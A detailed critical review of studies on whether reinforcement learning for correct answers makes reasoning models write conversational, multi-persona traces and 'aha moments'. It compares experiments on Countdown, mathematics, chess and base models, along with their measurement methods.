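*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) traces interest in such changes to the paper on DeepSeek-R1-Zero by Guo and colleagues, which highlighted passages where the model interrupts itself with "Wait" and re-evaluates its work, sometimes before reaching a correct answer. These "aha moments", as they became known, suggested that a model could learn to reflect without being shown how. But a few passages do not show how common the behaviour is or whether it helps, and base models sometimes write this way before any reinforcement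 learning.

### A base model learns Countdown

The accuracy-only run by Kim and colleagues is the experiment closest to the question. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model, on Countdown for 250 steps of PPO, with a reward for correct answers and a small one for format. The prompt gave the model the numbers, the target, the rules and an instruction to show its work between a pair of markers. It did not mention dialogue, doubt or checking. Every ten steps, the model attempted the same 1,024 held-out puzzles, and the judge model counted the behaviours in its traces.

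Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. The behaviours followed different courses:

| Behaviour | Course over the 250 steps |
|---|---|
| Question-answering | Rises first and fastest |
| Conflict of perspectives | Starts later, then rises through the rest of training |
| Perspective shift | Rises alongside conflict until about step 160, then falls |
| Reconciliation | Stays low |
| Verification | Rises the most among the cognitive strategies, in step with question-answering |
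| Backtracking | Rises after conflict |
| Subgoal setting and backward chaining | Rise modestly, then decline |

Questions and objections became more common as this model learned, even though nobody had taught it to converse or rewarded it for doing so. This is evidence for the "spontaneous" part of the claim.

It is less clear what the increase consists of, because one line of ordinary trial and error can raise several curves at once. Suppose the model is trying to reach 32 and writes, "Let's try 30 + 25 − 3 × 4. This gives 43, which is not 32." The judge can count this as an answered question, a verification and a conflict, and the next attempt as a perspective shift. This overlap would explain why question-answering and verification move together.

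A reward for correct answers should encourage trial and error in this puzzle. If each attempted sum has a 10% chance of reaching the target, and the attempts are independent, a trace with *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and attempts are independent, at least one of eight will succeed 57% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but traces that try more sums still earn more reward, so the model learns to try more sums and to report each failure. The counts of questions and conflicts would therefore rise even if nothing in the trace resembled a second speaker.

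Conflict kept rising after perspective shifts began to decline, which trial and error alone does not explain. If every failed sum counted equally as a conflict and a perspective shift, the two should also have fallen together. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could now reach answers with fewer shifts. The model may also have begun to check each attempt more often before moving on, which would add objections without adding new approaches.

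Reconciliation stayed flat during training, which is the result hardest to fit with the idea of a debate. Kim and colleagues interpret it as a sign that approaches compete instead of "forming an effective ensemble". The task may explain this, since a sum either reaches the target or misses it, and two failed sums leave nothing to reconcile. But reconciliation was one of the behaviours that most distinguished DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B from their instruction-tuned counterparts. The one run that isolates the effect of the reward did not reproduce that difference, so the difference may come from the examples those models learned from or from their broader range of problems.

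The measurement method also limits what the curves can show. Kim and colleagues describe no adjustment for trace length here, although they made one when comparing finished models. They also smoothed each curve with an exponential moving average of span 9, so under the usual definition each new measurement contributes only a fifth of the plotted value. If they smoothed across checkpoints taken every ten steps, the average lag is about four checkpoints, or 40 steps, and the peak near step 160 may have come earlier. The order in which the behaviours appear is more reliable than the step numbers, because the smoothing delays all of them alike.

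The experiment also lacks a run with an uninformative reward, such as one that scores traces at random. Such a run would show how much the model's style drifts under repeated updates when correctness has no influence. The three conditions that Kim and colleagues compare use the same reward and differ in what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

### The two personas at step 120

The claim about personas has much less evidence behind it than the claim about behaviours. Kim and colleagues illustrate the change in style by quoting the model at two points in training. It works through combinations mechanically at step 40, but by step 120 it writes "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". They report that two simulated personas had appeared by step 120, with different personalities according to the judge.

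These profiles appear to come from one quoted trace at each step. The judge scores traces one at a time, and the article describes the result at step 40 as a single "agent" with one profile. None of its plots shows how the number of voices or the spread of their personalities changes during training. Readers cannot tell whether two voices appeared in most of the 1,024 traces at step 120 or in only a few, or whether they were still there at step 250. Kim and colleagues had the traces and a method for scoring them, so they could have plotted these changes.

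The main text and the caption of the accompanying figure also describe the two personas differently:

| | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical problem-solver | One of the two personas, with high conscientiousness and low openness | Not among the two |
| Trial-and-error thinker | The other persona, with high openness and extraversion | One of the two, less extraverted and more agreeable than the voice at step 40 |
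| Reflection on whether the puzzle can be solved | Mediates between the two, with signs of neuroticism | The other persona, more open and much less conscientious than the voice at step 40 |

The text and the caption describe different pairs of personas. The only persona in both pairs is the trial-and-error thinker, which is high in extraversion in the text but, in the caption, less extraverted than a persona that was already fairly low. The discrepancy might come from a revision of the article or from the judge evaluating the same trace twice. Either way, the profiles are too unstable to show that training produced these particular personas.

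Kim and colleagues treat the pronoun "we" as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group, but people often use "we" when only one person is writing or speaking. Mathematicians use it in single-author papers and teachers use it at the blackboard, and a base model's training data includes a great deal of both. One person working alone could easily write "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". Better evidence of a group would be one voice addressing another as "you", or answering a point that it attributes to someone else. It would also help to know how often the model wrote "we" before this training, since a rise from a low starting rate would at least show a change in style.

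### What the Llama experiment repeats

Kim and colleagues repeated part of the work with Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model of similar size. After 150 steps, a version first fine-tuned on written dialogues had reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for a version fine-tuned on monologues. This comparison tests whether dialogue is a useful starting point, not whether it appears in a model that wasn't first fine-tuned on it. The main article includes a Llama condition without fine-tuning but plots only its accuracy, and the curves for individual behaviours come from Qwen.

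The evidence that conversational behaviour emerges under accuracy-only reward comes mainly from one small Qwen model on one kind of puzzle. Qwen models may also be unusually prone to checking their own work, so it would have been especially useful to see how the untuned Llama model's behaviour changed during training.

### A million traces with few changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reached a much more sceptical conclusion from a larger collection of traces. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and looked for reasoning shifts, or changes of strategy. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides blocking vehicles aside to free a car. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B trained only on mathematics.

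Every 50 training steps, each model wrote eight traces for each test problem at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choice is). This produced just over a million traces.

A trace counted as containing a shift only if it had both an explicit cue, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "this fails because", and a material revision, such as rejecting an earlier hypothesis or changing the method. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o then judged whether a material revision followed. If GPT-4o was uncertain or returned an invalid answer, the trace counted as having no shift.

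Overall, 6.31% of the traces contained a shift. The rates and the accompanying accuracies varied widely:

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
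| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Rush Hour contributes about 70% of all the shifts, and the model almost never solved it. Leaving it out lowers the overall shift rate to about 2.8%. Including it distorts the most quoted accuracy comparison for the small model, 2.57% with a shift against 16.44% without one. More than four fifths of that model's shifts come from Rush Hour, where traces fail with or without a shift, so the pooled gap mostly reflects where the shifts occurred. In mathematics, where the results are far more informative, all three models were less accurate when they changed strategy.

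These results don't establish that changing strategy caused the errors. A model has more reason to change course when the problem is hard or its first approach has gone wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accounted for problem difficulty by comparing traces on the same problem. For the small model at a temperature of 0.7, this reduced the gap in mathematics between traces with and without a shift from 11.8 percentage points to about 6. The comparison doesn't rule out the effect of a bad start, because two attempts at the same problem can begin differently, and the model has reason to change course only in the one that began worse. The data show that shifts are a poor sign of success, but not how the same traces would have turned out without them.

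Shifted traces were twice as accurate on crosswords, but the prompt may explain this apparent exception. It contained a worked example in which the solver tries one reading of the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", rejects it, and arrives at INSOLE. The same clue was in the test set, and one published example of an aha moment is a trace that solves it in nearly the same words as the prompt. At temperature zero, only about 72 shifted crossword traces were correct, while this clue accounts for 160 of the traces at that temperature. Copying from the prompt could therefore produce much or all of the apparent benefit.

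### Strict aha moments and a forced second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also gave "aha moment" a formal definition, which applies to a problem *q* at a training checkpoint *k*. Let P_i be the model's accuracy on *q* at checkpoint *i*, and S_i the share of its traces that contain a shift. An aha moment requires all of the following:

- P_i < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint, so the model had been failing
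- S_i < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint, so it had rarely changed strategy on this problem
- accuracy among the shifted traces at *k* exceeds P_k by more than δ₃

The thresholds δ₁ and δ₂ were usually one eighth or one quarter, or one or two of the eight traces. In mathematics, between 0.05% and 0.57% of problem–checkpoint pairs qualified under the best-ranked settings, depending on temperature.

Even these cases may be luck. In all five published mathematics examples, exactly one of the eight traces contained a shift, and it was the only correct one, so the measured gain is as large as possible but rests on a single success. In one of these traces, the model calculates an angle as −40 degrees, then changes the answer to 40 because the angle should be positive. This revises an earlier claim and gives the right answer, but few people would call it an insight.

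Reconsidering can help when the model is prompted to do it. In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again on each problem it had answered, adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the small model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right ones to wrong. The gain was largest, about 15 points, in the fifth of traces where the model had been least certain of its words.

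Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.97 points, but Llama 3.1-8B lost 4.19. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe no second pass without the added sentence, so some of the improvement may come from having another attempt. Still, one stock sentence can prompt a Qwen model to take a useful critical second look, even though the critical remarks it writes unprompted usually accompany failure.

### Which rates to trust

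The paper also tested DeepSeek-R1 with the same detector but reports conflicting rates. Its main text gives the share of MATH-500 traces in which R1 shifted strategy as 0.00–0.25% and cites an appendix table, but that table lists 4.70–5.17%, and a table in the main text gives 4.96%.

The higher figure is almost certainly the intended one. The appendix lists 188, 207, 204 and 194 shifts at the four shared temperatures, each out of 4,000 traces, for a total of 793 in 16,000, or 4.96%. The same calculation gives the 2.51% reported for GPT-4o, where the text also gives a lower range than the table. The lower numbers in the text probably come from an earlier version of the detector or the data.

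A rate of 5% still seems low for a model whose traces are full of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The detector checked only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, roughly 700 words, and R1 often writes much more. R1 also answered only 53–56% of the problems correctly in traces without a shift, compared with 64–69% for GPT-4o. A reasoning model should do at least as well as GPT-4o at mathematics, so the set-up may have kept R1 from reasoning as it normally does.

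The rates within the training runs are not fully consistent either. A looser detector that counted any cue word flagged 1.2% of the small model's mathematics traces at a temperature of 0.7. The paper elsewhere gives 2.17% for the stricter detector at the same temperature, although a stricter test should flag fewer traces. All of the figures show that shifts are uncommon in these models, but their exact frequency is uncertain.

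d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro state in their abstract that shifts "do not become more frequent with training", but their paper does not show the evidence for this. The tables and figures organised by training stage report whether shifted traces are more accurate, and none gives the share of shifted traces at each checkpoint. The researchers have released the trained models and checkpoints, so others can check the claim.

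### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree more than their titles suggest, because they counted different things. The judge used by Kim and colleagues can record a conflict and a perspective shift for every failed sum in a Countdown trace. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's instructions to their human annotators don't treat keeping to one method and fixing small errors as a shift, so the count for the same trace would probably be zero. The first measure can therefore increase greatly without any increase in the second.

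The judges also worked from nearly opposite instructions. Kim and colleagues listed "wait" and error correction among the signs of a new perspective. The judge in the other study was told, "Be conservative; these events are rare," which presupposes part of the result. The detector agreed well with a majority vote of human annotators on 20 traces (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the individual annotators agreed only moderately with one another (0.42), so people found a change of strategy hard to identify.

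The training differed in ways that would affect the behaviour itself:

| | Kim and colleagues | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base model, 3 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned models, 1.5 to 8 billion |
| Reward | Correct answer and format | The same for mathematics; extra terms for crosswords and Rush Hour |
| Prompt | Asks the model to show its work | Asks the model to recheck and try again if something fails |
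| Change in accuracy | Near 0 to about 58% | Gains of 4 to 8 points in mathematics, 2 in crosswords and almost none in Rush Hour |

Only the mathematics runs on the right come close to accuracy-only training, and even they began from models that had learned from example responses. In crosswords, part of the reward increased with the length of the reasoning. In Rush Hour, the model earned partial credit for plans that began correctly or brought the car closer to the exit. The prompts asked for reconsideration from the first step, so these runs could not test whether the models would reconsider without being asked. If the instruction had already produced most of the shifts these models could write, training could add fewer.

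The most important difference is probably how much the model learned. A model whose accuracy improves by only four points has probably changed little in style either. The training set-up also discouraged large changes. It penalized the model for drifting from a fixed reference copy and limited each response to 750 tokens in mathematics and about 300 in the other tasks, which rarely leaves enough room to abandon one method and complete another.

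Model size explains less, because the three-billion-parameter model falls within the range of sizes in the other study. The choice of algorithm is also an unlikely cause, because Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between PPO and GRPO in how well their model learned, though they do not report whether the two produced the same style.

The tasks themselves push in different directions, as a small calculation shows. Return to the group of 16 Countdown traces in which four succeed, so that each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose eight of the traces contain an objection. If three of the four successes are among them, the average advantage of an objecting trace is

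(3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58) / 8 ≈ +0.29

and the update makes such traces more likely. If only one success is among them, the average is (1 × 1.73 − 7 × 0.58) / 8 ≈ −0.29, and the update makes them less likely. The reward has no fixed preference for objections. It favours them where they are over-represented among the successes.

In the mathematics runs, shifted traces did worse than other attempts at the same problem, so the reward should have discouraged shifts or at best had no effect on them. This fits the claim that shifts did not become more common. In Countdown, where another attempt often succeeds and each failure is easy to recognise, the reward probably had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues do not report whether traces with more conflict were more often correct at a given step, which would test this explanation directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026)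 introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and conversational behaviour would be a natural trait to study with it.

Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy-only training can make a base model question and check its work more often when doing so helps it find answers, but does not reliably make models change strategy. Neither study shows that this training gives models distinct personalities.

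### Later runs have tracked actions more than voices

More recent studies of reinforcement learning describe similar changes without dividing the model into speakers. *CodeMidas* (2026) compared early and late attempts by a model learning to write software. In the late attempts, the model explored the existing code more, drafted more of its changes in its reasoning before making them, and tested its work in more varied ways. The increase in exploration carried over to three other coding benchmarks, but the variety of its tests rose on only some of them.

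*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports a similar rise in exploration for agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools. It combined statistics from about 11,000 training attempts with a judge model's reading of 30 pairs of traces, each pair showing the same task before and after training. The trained model generally thought more, called more tools and attempted more fixes, although it became more concise on a sizeable minority of tasks. Its conversations and thinking kept getting longer after the reward stopped improving, until the model overextended itself. Questioning or checking may likewise keep increasing late in a run without improving the answers.

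Personas can diverge under other rewards. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let Qwen3.5-2B choose its own reward, and 60 training runs ended with somewhat different personas. These differences were between separately trained models, not between voices inside one trace.

Researchers could test the persona claim directly using checkpoints from an accuracy-only run. They would give the judge traces of similar length, without revealing which training step each came from, and plot the number of voices and the differences between them over time. They would also need to repeat the run with different random seeds. If the same two characters kept appearing at about the same stage and remained recognisable from puzzle to puzzle, that would give the claim support that a single trace at step 120 cannot.

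## Comparisons of starting models: what was there before the training

If conversational text becomes more common during accuracy-only training, the training may have created it, or the base model may already have written that way occasionally and the reward made it more frequent. To find out which, researchers examine base models before any reinforcement learning, or give the same training to models that start with different habits.

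### How selection can spread a style

Suppose a base model writes 5% of its solutions as dialogues, which are correct 30% of the time, and 95% as monologues, which are correct 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 samples, 15 would be correct dialogues and 190 correct monologues. A simple form of accuracy-only training keeps only these 205 samples and trains the model to imitate them. Dialogues now make up 15/205, or 7.3%, of the samples the model learns from.

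If the two accuracies stay fixed, each round multiplies the ratio of dialogues to monologues by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. After *n* rounds,

dialogues / monologues = (5/95) × 1.5ⁿ

After ten rounds the ratio is about 3, so dialogues make up about 75% of the output. Overall accuracy has risen from 20.5% to 27.5%, although neither style has become more accurate. Someone who read ten samples at the start would have had a 60% chance of seeing no dialogue, and could easily conclude that training had created it. In the persona selection model, a theory about the characters that AI assistants display, later training likewise selects from what pretraining supplied.

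Training can't amplify a style that the starting model never produces, because there is never a correct example to reinforce. But a long run can amplify a very rare style that a short run would probably miss. Suppose a style appears once in 100,000 traces. The Countdown run by Kim and colleagues lasted 250 steps, with 128 puzzles per step and four attempts at each, or 128,000 traces, so the style would appear about once. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million traces, so it would appear about 53 times.

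Real training differs from this example in two ways. First, the accuracies change, and if monologues become as accurate as dialogues, the mixture stops shifting. Second, a network uses the same parameters for everything it writes, so reinforcing one kind of sentence can make others more likely, including combinations the model has never produced. A base model that writes questions, answers and objections separately might learn to combine them into dialogues, whereas in the example a kind of response that starts at zero stays there.

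### What base models already write

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which makes it the most informative base model to examine. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 competition mathematics questions with R1-Zero's prompt template in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They looked for self-reflection by combining a keyword search with a language model's judgement.

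Researchers found a fair amount of self-reflection in the base model before any reinforcement learning. In its answer to a problem about Pascal's triangle, the model inserts the stage direction "awkward silence" and continues, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Stage directions are common in online chat and role-play but not in mathematics, so the model was probably drawing on conversational text from its pretraining. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, which suggests that training amplified the behavior, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

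Qwen's base models, which researchers use in most small-scale replications, make it harder to tell what the training added. Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 models they tested answered every question even without a template, and they suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. Templates could also hide abilities these models already had. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% when given the bare question and 0.0% with the R1 template. Training that starts with the R1 template would raise accuracy sharply, but part of the gain would come from recovering an existing ability.

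This may matter for the run by Kim and colleagues, where Qwen-2.5-3B started near zero on Countdown. Liu and colleagues tested neither that model nor Countdown. But if the model's first traces often failed to attempt the puzzle properly, the judge would have had few attempts to label. Some of the early rise in question-answering would then come from the model starting to do the task rather than starting to converse.

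Liu and colleagues also identified a cause of longer traces unrelated to better reasoning. GRPO, the algorithm used for R1-Zero, divides each trace's contribution by its length. If two failed traces have the same advantage of −0.58, but one has 200 tokens and the other 1,000, the penalty per token is five times weaker in the longer one. Training therefore discourages long failures less than short ones. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO. Since longer traces have more room for objections and second attempts, some of the apparent growth in dialogue could be a side effect of the algorithm.

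Other studies from 2025 tested whether a model's starting habits affect what it can learn. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers attributed the gap to four behaviours, whose definitions Kim and colleagues later borrowed:

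- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or abandoning a failing path to try another
- subgoal setting, or dividing the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen already showed these behaviours before training, while Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on traces that contained the behaviours, and after the same reinforcement learning it matched or exceeded Qwen. Traces with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they contained the behaviours, but traces padded with filler to a similar length did not help. Having the behaviours before reinforcement learning therefore affected the result, and Llama learned them from examples with a single narrator.

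Nobody outside Qwen knows exactly what data its models were pretrained on. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data, in which some solutions were written as code and others as prose. During reinforcement learning, the models' output converged on the format of one data source, and the other formats nearly disappeared. Which format won depended partly on model size, with smaller models tending towards code and larger ones towards prose. This is close to the selection example, except that real training can displace the losing formats much faster.

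In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) left a base model's parameters unchanged and steered its internal activity towards particular kinds of reasoning step, using a trained reasoning model to decide when each step was needed. On mathematics problems, this closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two models while steering only 12% of tokens. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, but the reasoning model supplied the timing, so training had contributed something. The steps were actions such as checking a result, and the experiment did not look for personas.

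### The history of the word "wait"

Much of the impression that R1 argues with itself comes from the word "wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models, counting its occurrences per 1,000 tokens in answers to mathematics problems. They treated a model as lacking the word if it used it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

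In 18 runs of reinforcement learning that started from base models lacking the word "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Similar phrases, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

Three descendants of one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, show the contrast:

| Model | Training after the base model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
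|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | Less than 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's traces | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 4.42 |

The first model scored 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. The second scored 89.5% and wrote it about once every 300 tokens. On these problems, a model could reach similar accuracy whether or not it used the word often.

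In most of the histories that Kou and colleagues traced, the model picked up "wait" from training data. Of 14 models that started without the word and learned from reasoning traces, 13 adopted it. The fully open model OLMo-3 provides the clearest timeline because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. After the main stage of pretraining, it used "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate jumped to 4.03 during mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to 12.7. The timeline doesn't show which documents supplied the word.

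Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not always increase a model's use of a word it inherited, and can even remove the word. A different GRPO recipe, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, did not multiply the same OLMo-3 base's use of "wait". In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a model the word by fine-tuning, and their GRPO training then erased it.

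The reward can also change how a model uses words such as "wait". Kou and colleagues gave models partial solutions with and without an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether such a word followed within two sentences. After OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, these words distinguished errors from correct steps better, but the model also used them more readily overall.

These findings seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' claim that nearly all base models already reflect on their work. The studies probably differ because a model can check a result without writing "wait", and Liu and colleagues searched for a wider range of expressions. In Kim and colleagues' Countdown run, for example, the model learned to note failed attempts with phrases such as "Again no luck", which a count of "wait" would miss. So a reward can teach a model to check its work, but the expressions that make R1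 sound like several people come mainly from text it was trained on.

Kou and colleagues warn that a judge model reversed the trend that human labels showed in how often models revised their work. Kim and colleagues did compare their judge with a human rater, and for behaviours such as verification the sample included 50 traces from the training run. But good agreement across a mixed sample does not rule out an error that grows as a model's style changes, which could distort the measured trends.

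### Whether training can add something new

The one exception among the 18 runs is the best candidate for a new habit. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as high, and most of the occurrences introduced real corrections. When the same recipe was applied to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, the rate stayed below the threshold. Kou and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had a latent habit from pretraining data rich in reasoning. The single occurrence before reinforcement learning is consistent with this, but the contents of that data are not public.

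Chess allows a more controlled test because researchers can list every legal move and measure how likely a model is to choose each. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models on traces that explored possible continuations, then applied GRPO to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right.

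They asked how pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning, and also what reinforcement learning does to the model, including whether it merely sharpens existing preferences. Uniform sharpening would follow the rule

new probability of a move ∝ (old probability)^α, with α > 1

For example, if three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and α is 2, the new probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move gains probability and the others lose it, but their order never changes, so a correct move that starts outside the top three always stays outside.

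On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, which uniform sharpening cannot do. It also strengthened wrong moves more often on these puzzles. This may be why training reliably improved the first answer but not the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed.

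Shen and colleagues present this as evidence in a dispute between researchers who think that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do and others who think that it combines old skills into new ones. The selection example suggests that the two sides are closer than they appear, because dialogue starts at 5% and overtakes monologue when the reward favours correct answers, regardless of which style was more common. The model could already produce a chess move that had a probability of 4%, so the chess results show that training can overturn a model's preferences, but not that it can create a behaviour the model was previously unable to produce.

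The chess models also learned to consider more alternatives at each position, although they did not look further ahead. Their traces consist entirely of moves, with nothing a reader could mistake for a conversation between personas. In this case, at least, a reward for correct answers encouraged the exploration of alternatives without dialogue. The models were first fine-tuned on branching traces, so the reward expanded a kind of search they had already learned from examples.

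The base model also determines whether there is anything useful to reinforce. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained a range of open base models with rewards for correct answers and found that their behaviour developed differently. Training failed when the problems were too hard for a model to explore successfully. A general claim that accuracy-only training produces voices would need to hold across such different base models. None of these base-model studies compared the number or character of the voices before and after training.

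### Fine-tuning on dialogue or monologue

Before reinforcement learning, Kim and colleagues taught some models to write dialogues and others to write monologues. They then compared how quickly the two groups learned Countdown.

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct generated 3,600 dialogues, split equally among two, three and four speakers. Six hundred dialogues that reached correct answers were selected, and a monologue with the correct answer was generated for each of the same problems. Each style had 500 examples for training and 100 for validation. After five passes through the training examples, every model was trained with PPO, using the usual reward for accuracy and format.

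| Model and training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | About 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | About 18% |

Both models learned faster after dialogue, and the Llama result makes it unlikely that the advantage is specific to Qwen. It is less clear whether the advantage lasts. According to the article's main text, dialogue leads to higher final accuracy, but according to the caption of the figure showing these curves, both groups eventually converge. If the caption is right, dialogue speeds up learning but does not raise final accuracy.

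Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure itself drives the improvement, because both sets of examples cover the same problems and reach the same answers. However, the examples differ in much more than the number of speakers:

| | Dialogue examples | Monologue examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the generating model | Simulate thinkers with distinct personas; disagreement can help | Reason step by step |
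| Opening | Descriptions of each thinker's personality and expertise | Straight into the problem |
| Mistakes | Sometimes made and then corrected | None in the published examples |
| Steps | Often restated or explained to the other speakers | Mostly stated once |

Visible error correction is probably the most important of these differences. In one published example, two thinkers try to find two numbers from their greatest common divisor and least common multiple. The first wrongly rejects the pair 2 and 7, claiming that the numbers share a factor. The second replies, "Wait a second. We can't discard (2, 7) just yet," and explains why. In the monologue for the same problem, the speaker accepts the pair immediately. Only the dialogue gives a model an example of noticing and repairing a mistake, which it must do in Countdown after a failed sum.

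Not all of the dialogues have this advantage. In another example, three thinkers track five people exchanging coloured balls. They take turns describing each exchange and never disagree, so the reasoning is almost identical to the monologue. Kim and colleagues could have compared training on dialogues with and without corrections. If the dialogues without corrections worked just as well, the number of speakers would look far more important.

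Length is another possible cause, since explaining a step to a partner takes more words. For Llama, the researchers merged the speakers' contributions into one reasoning block to keep the two kinds of example similar in length. Dialogue had a larger advantage in Llama than in Qwen, which is evidence that length is not the whole explanation. The result also suggests that the model can benefit without a separate block for each speaker, although the merged text presumably still read like a conversation.

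The article describes the examples as Countdown problems, but the three full pairs published in its supplement involve number theory, counting and exchanging balls, so it isn't certain which problems the examples covered. This matters because Countdown examples could teach tactics for the puzzle as well as a style of reasoning.

Gandhi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the missing control. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B before reinforcement learning on Countdown, but their examples showed checking and backtracking without characters. The large improvement that followed suggests that a model can gain most of the benefit from examples of mistakes handled well. The two studies used different examples and training settings, so their accuracies are not directly comparable. A decisive test would train a model on the same dialogues rewritten for a single narrator, with every mistake,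 correction and explanation kept.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to a different task. They fine-tuned models on Countdown dialogues and then used reinforcement learning to train them to classify 23,299 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. These models improved faster at first than models without fine-tuning. But this experiment had no monologue group, so any practice at writing out reasoning in the required form might have produced the same advantage. GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, wrote the dialogues this time, so the models may have learned more from them than a conversational style.

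### A model trained to hold dialogues

*DialogueReason* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included personas by design, using a system prompt that asked models to reason as a conversation between characters in a setting. The models were then trained with PPO, using a reward for answers that matched the reference. Since the prompt already asked for dialogue, the reward did not need to produce it.

They trained one version from QwQ-32B and compared it with the original. To test whether dialogue helps a model keep several lines of thought apart, they joined up to ten unrelated questions in a single prompt. These are the average accuracies across mathematics and science benchmarks:

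| Questions in the prompt | QwQ-32B | Dialogue version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 78.6% |

Dialogue slightly reduced accuracy on single questions, the usual test of reasoning, but improved it when the prompt contained several. The gain was largest on AIME problems, where the dialogue version scored 50.0% with eight questions in the prompt and the original scored 35.1%. Some of the gain may have come from the dialogue version's extra training, because Shu and colleagues do not describe a version of QwQ with the same training and an ordinary prompt. The dialogue version also opened a new scene for each question, and numbered headings might have kept the questions apart just as well.

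Shu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues disagree about whether text full of interruptions and changes of direction counts as dialogue. Shu and colleagues use QwQ-32B as a baseline, treating it as a typical monologue model, and criticise its repeated "Wait" as a sign of wandering attention. Kim and colleagues present the same model as a leading example of a society of thought, with several speakers, and found larger increases in conversational behaviour in it than in R1.

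Shu and colleagues also trained a version from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. This version wrote natural conversations with short exchanges, while the version trained from QwQ gave its characters long speeches that still read like monologues. Both were trained with the same kind of reward, so the difference probably came from habits QwQ had acquired in its earlier training.

Even these deliberate personas did not persist from one question to the next. In one published trace, the model generates a discussion of a physics question among experts in a "Quantum Café", then moves the scene to a "Theoretical Physics Hall" for the next question and replaces the experts with new characters suited to it.

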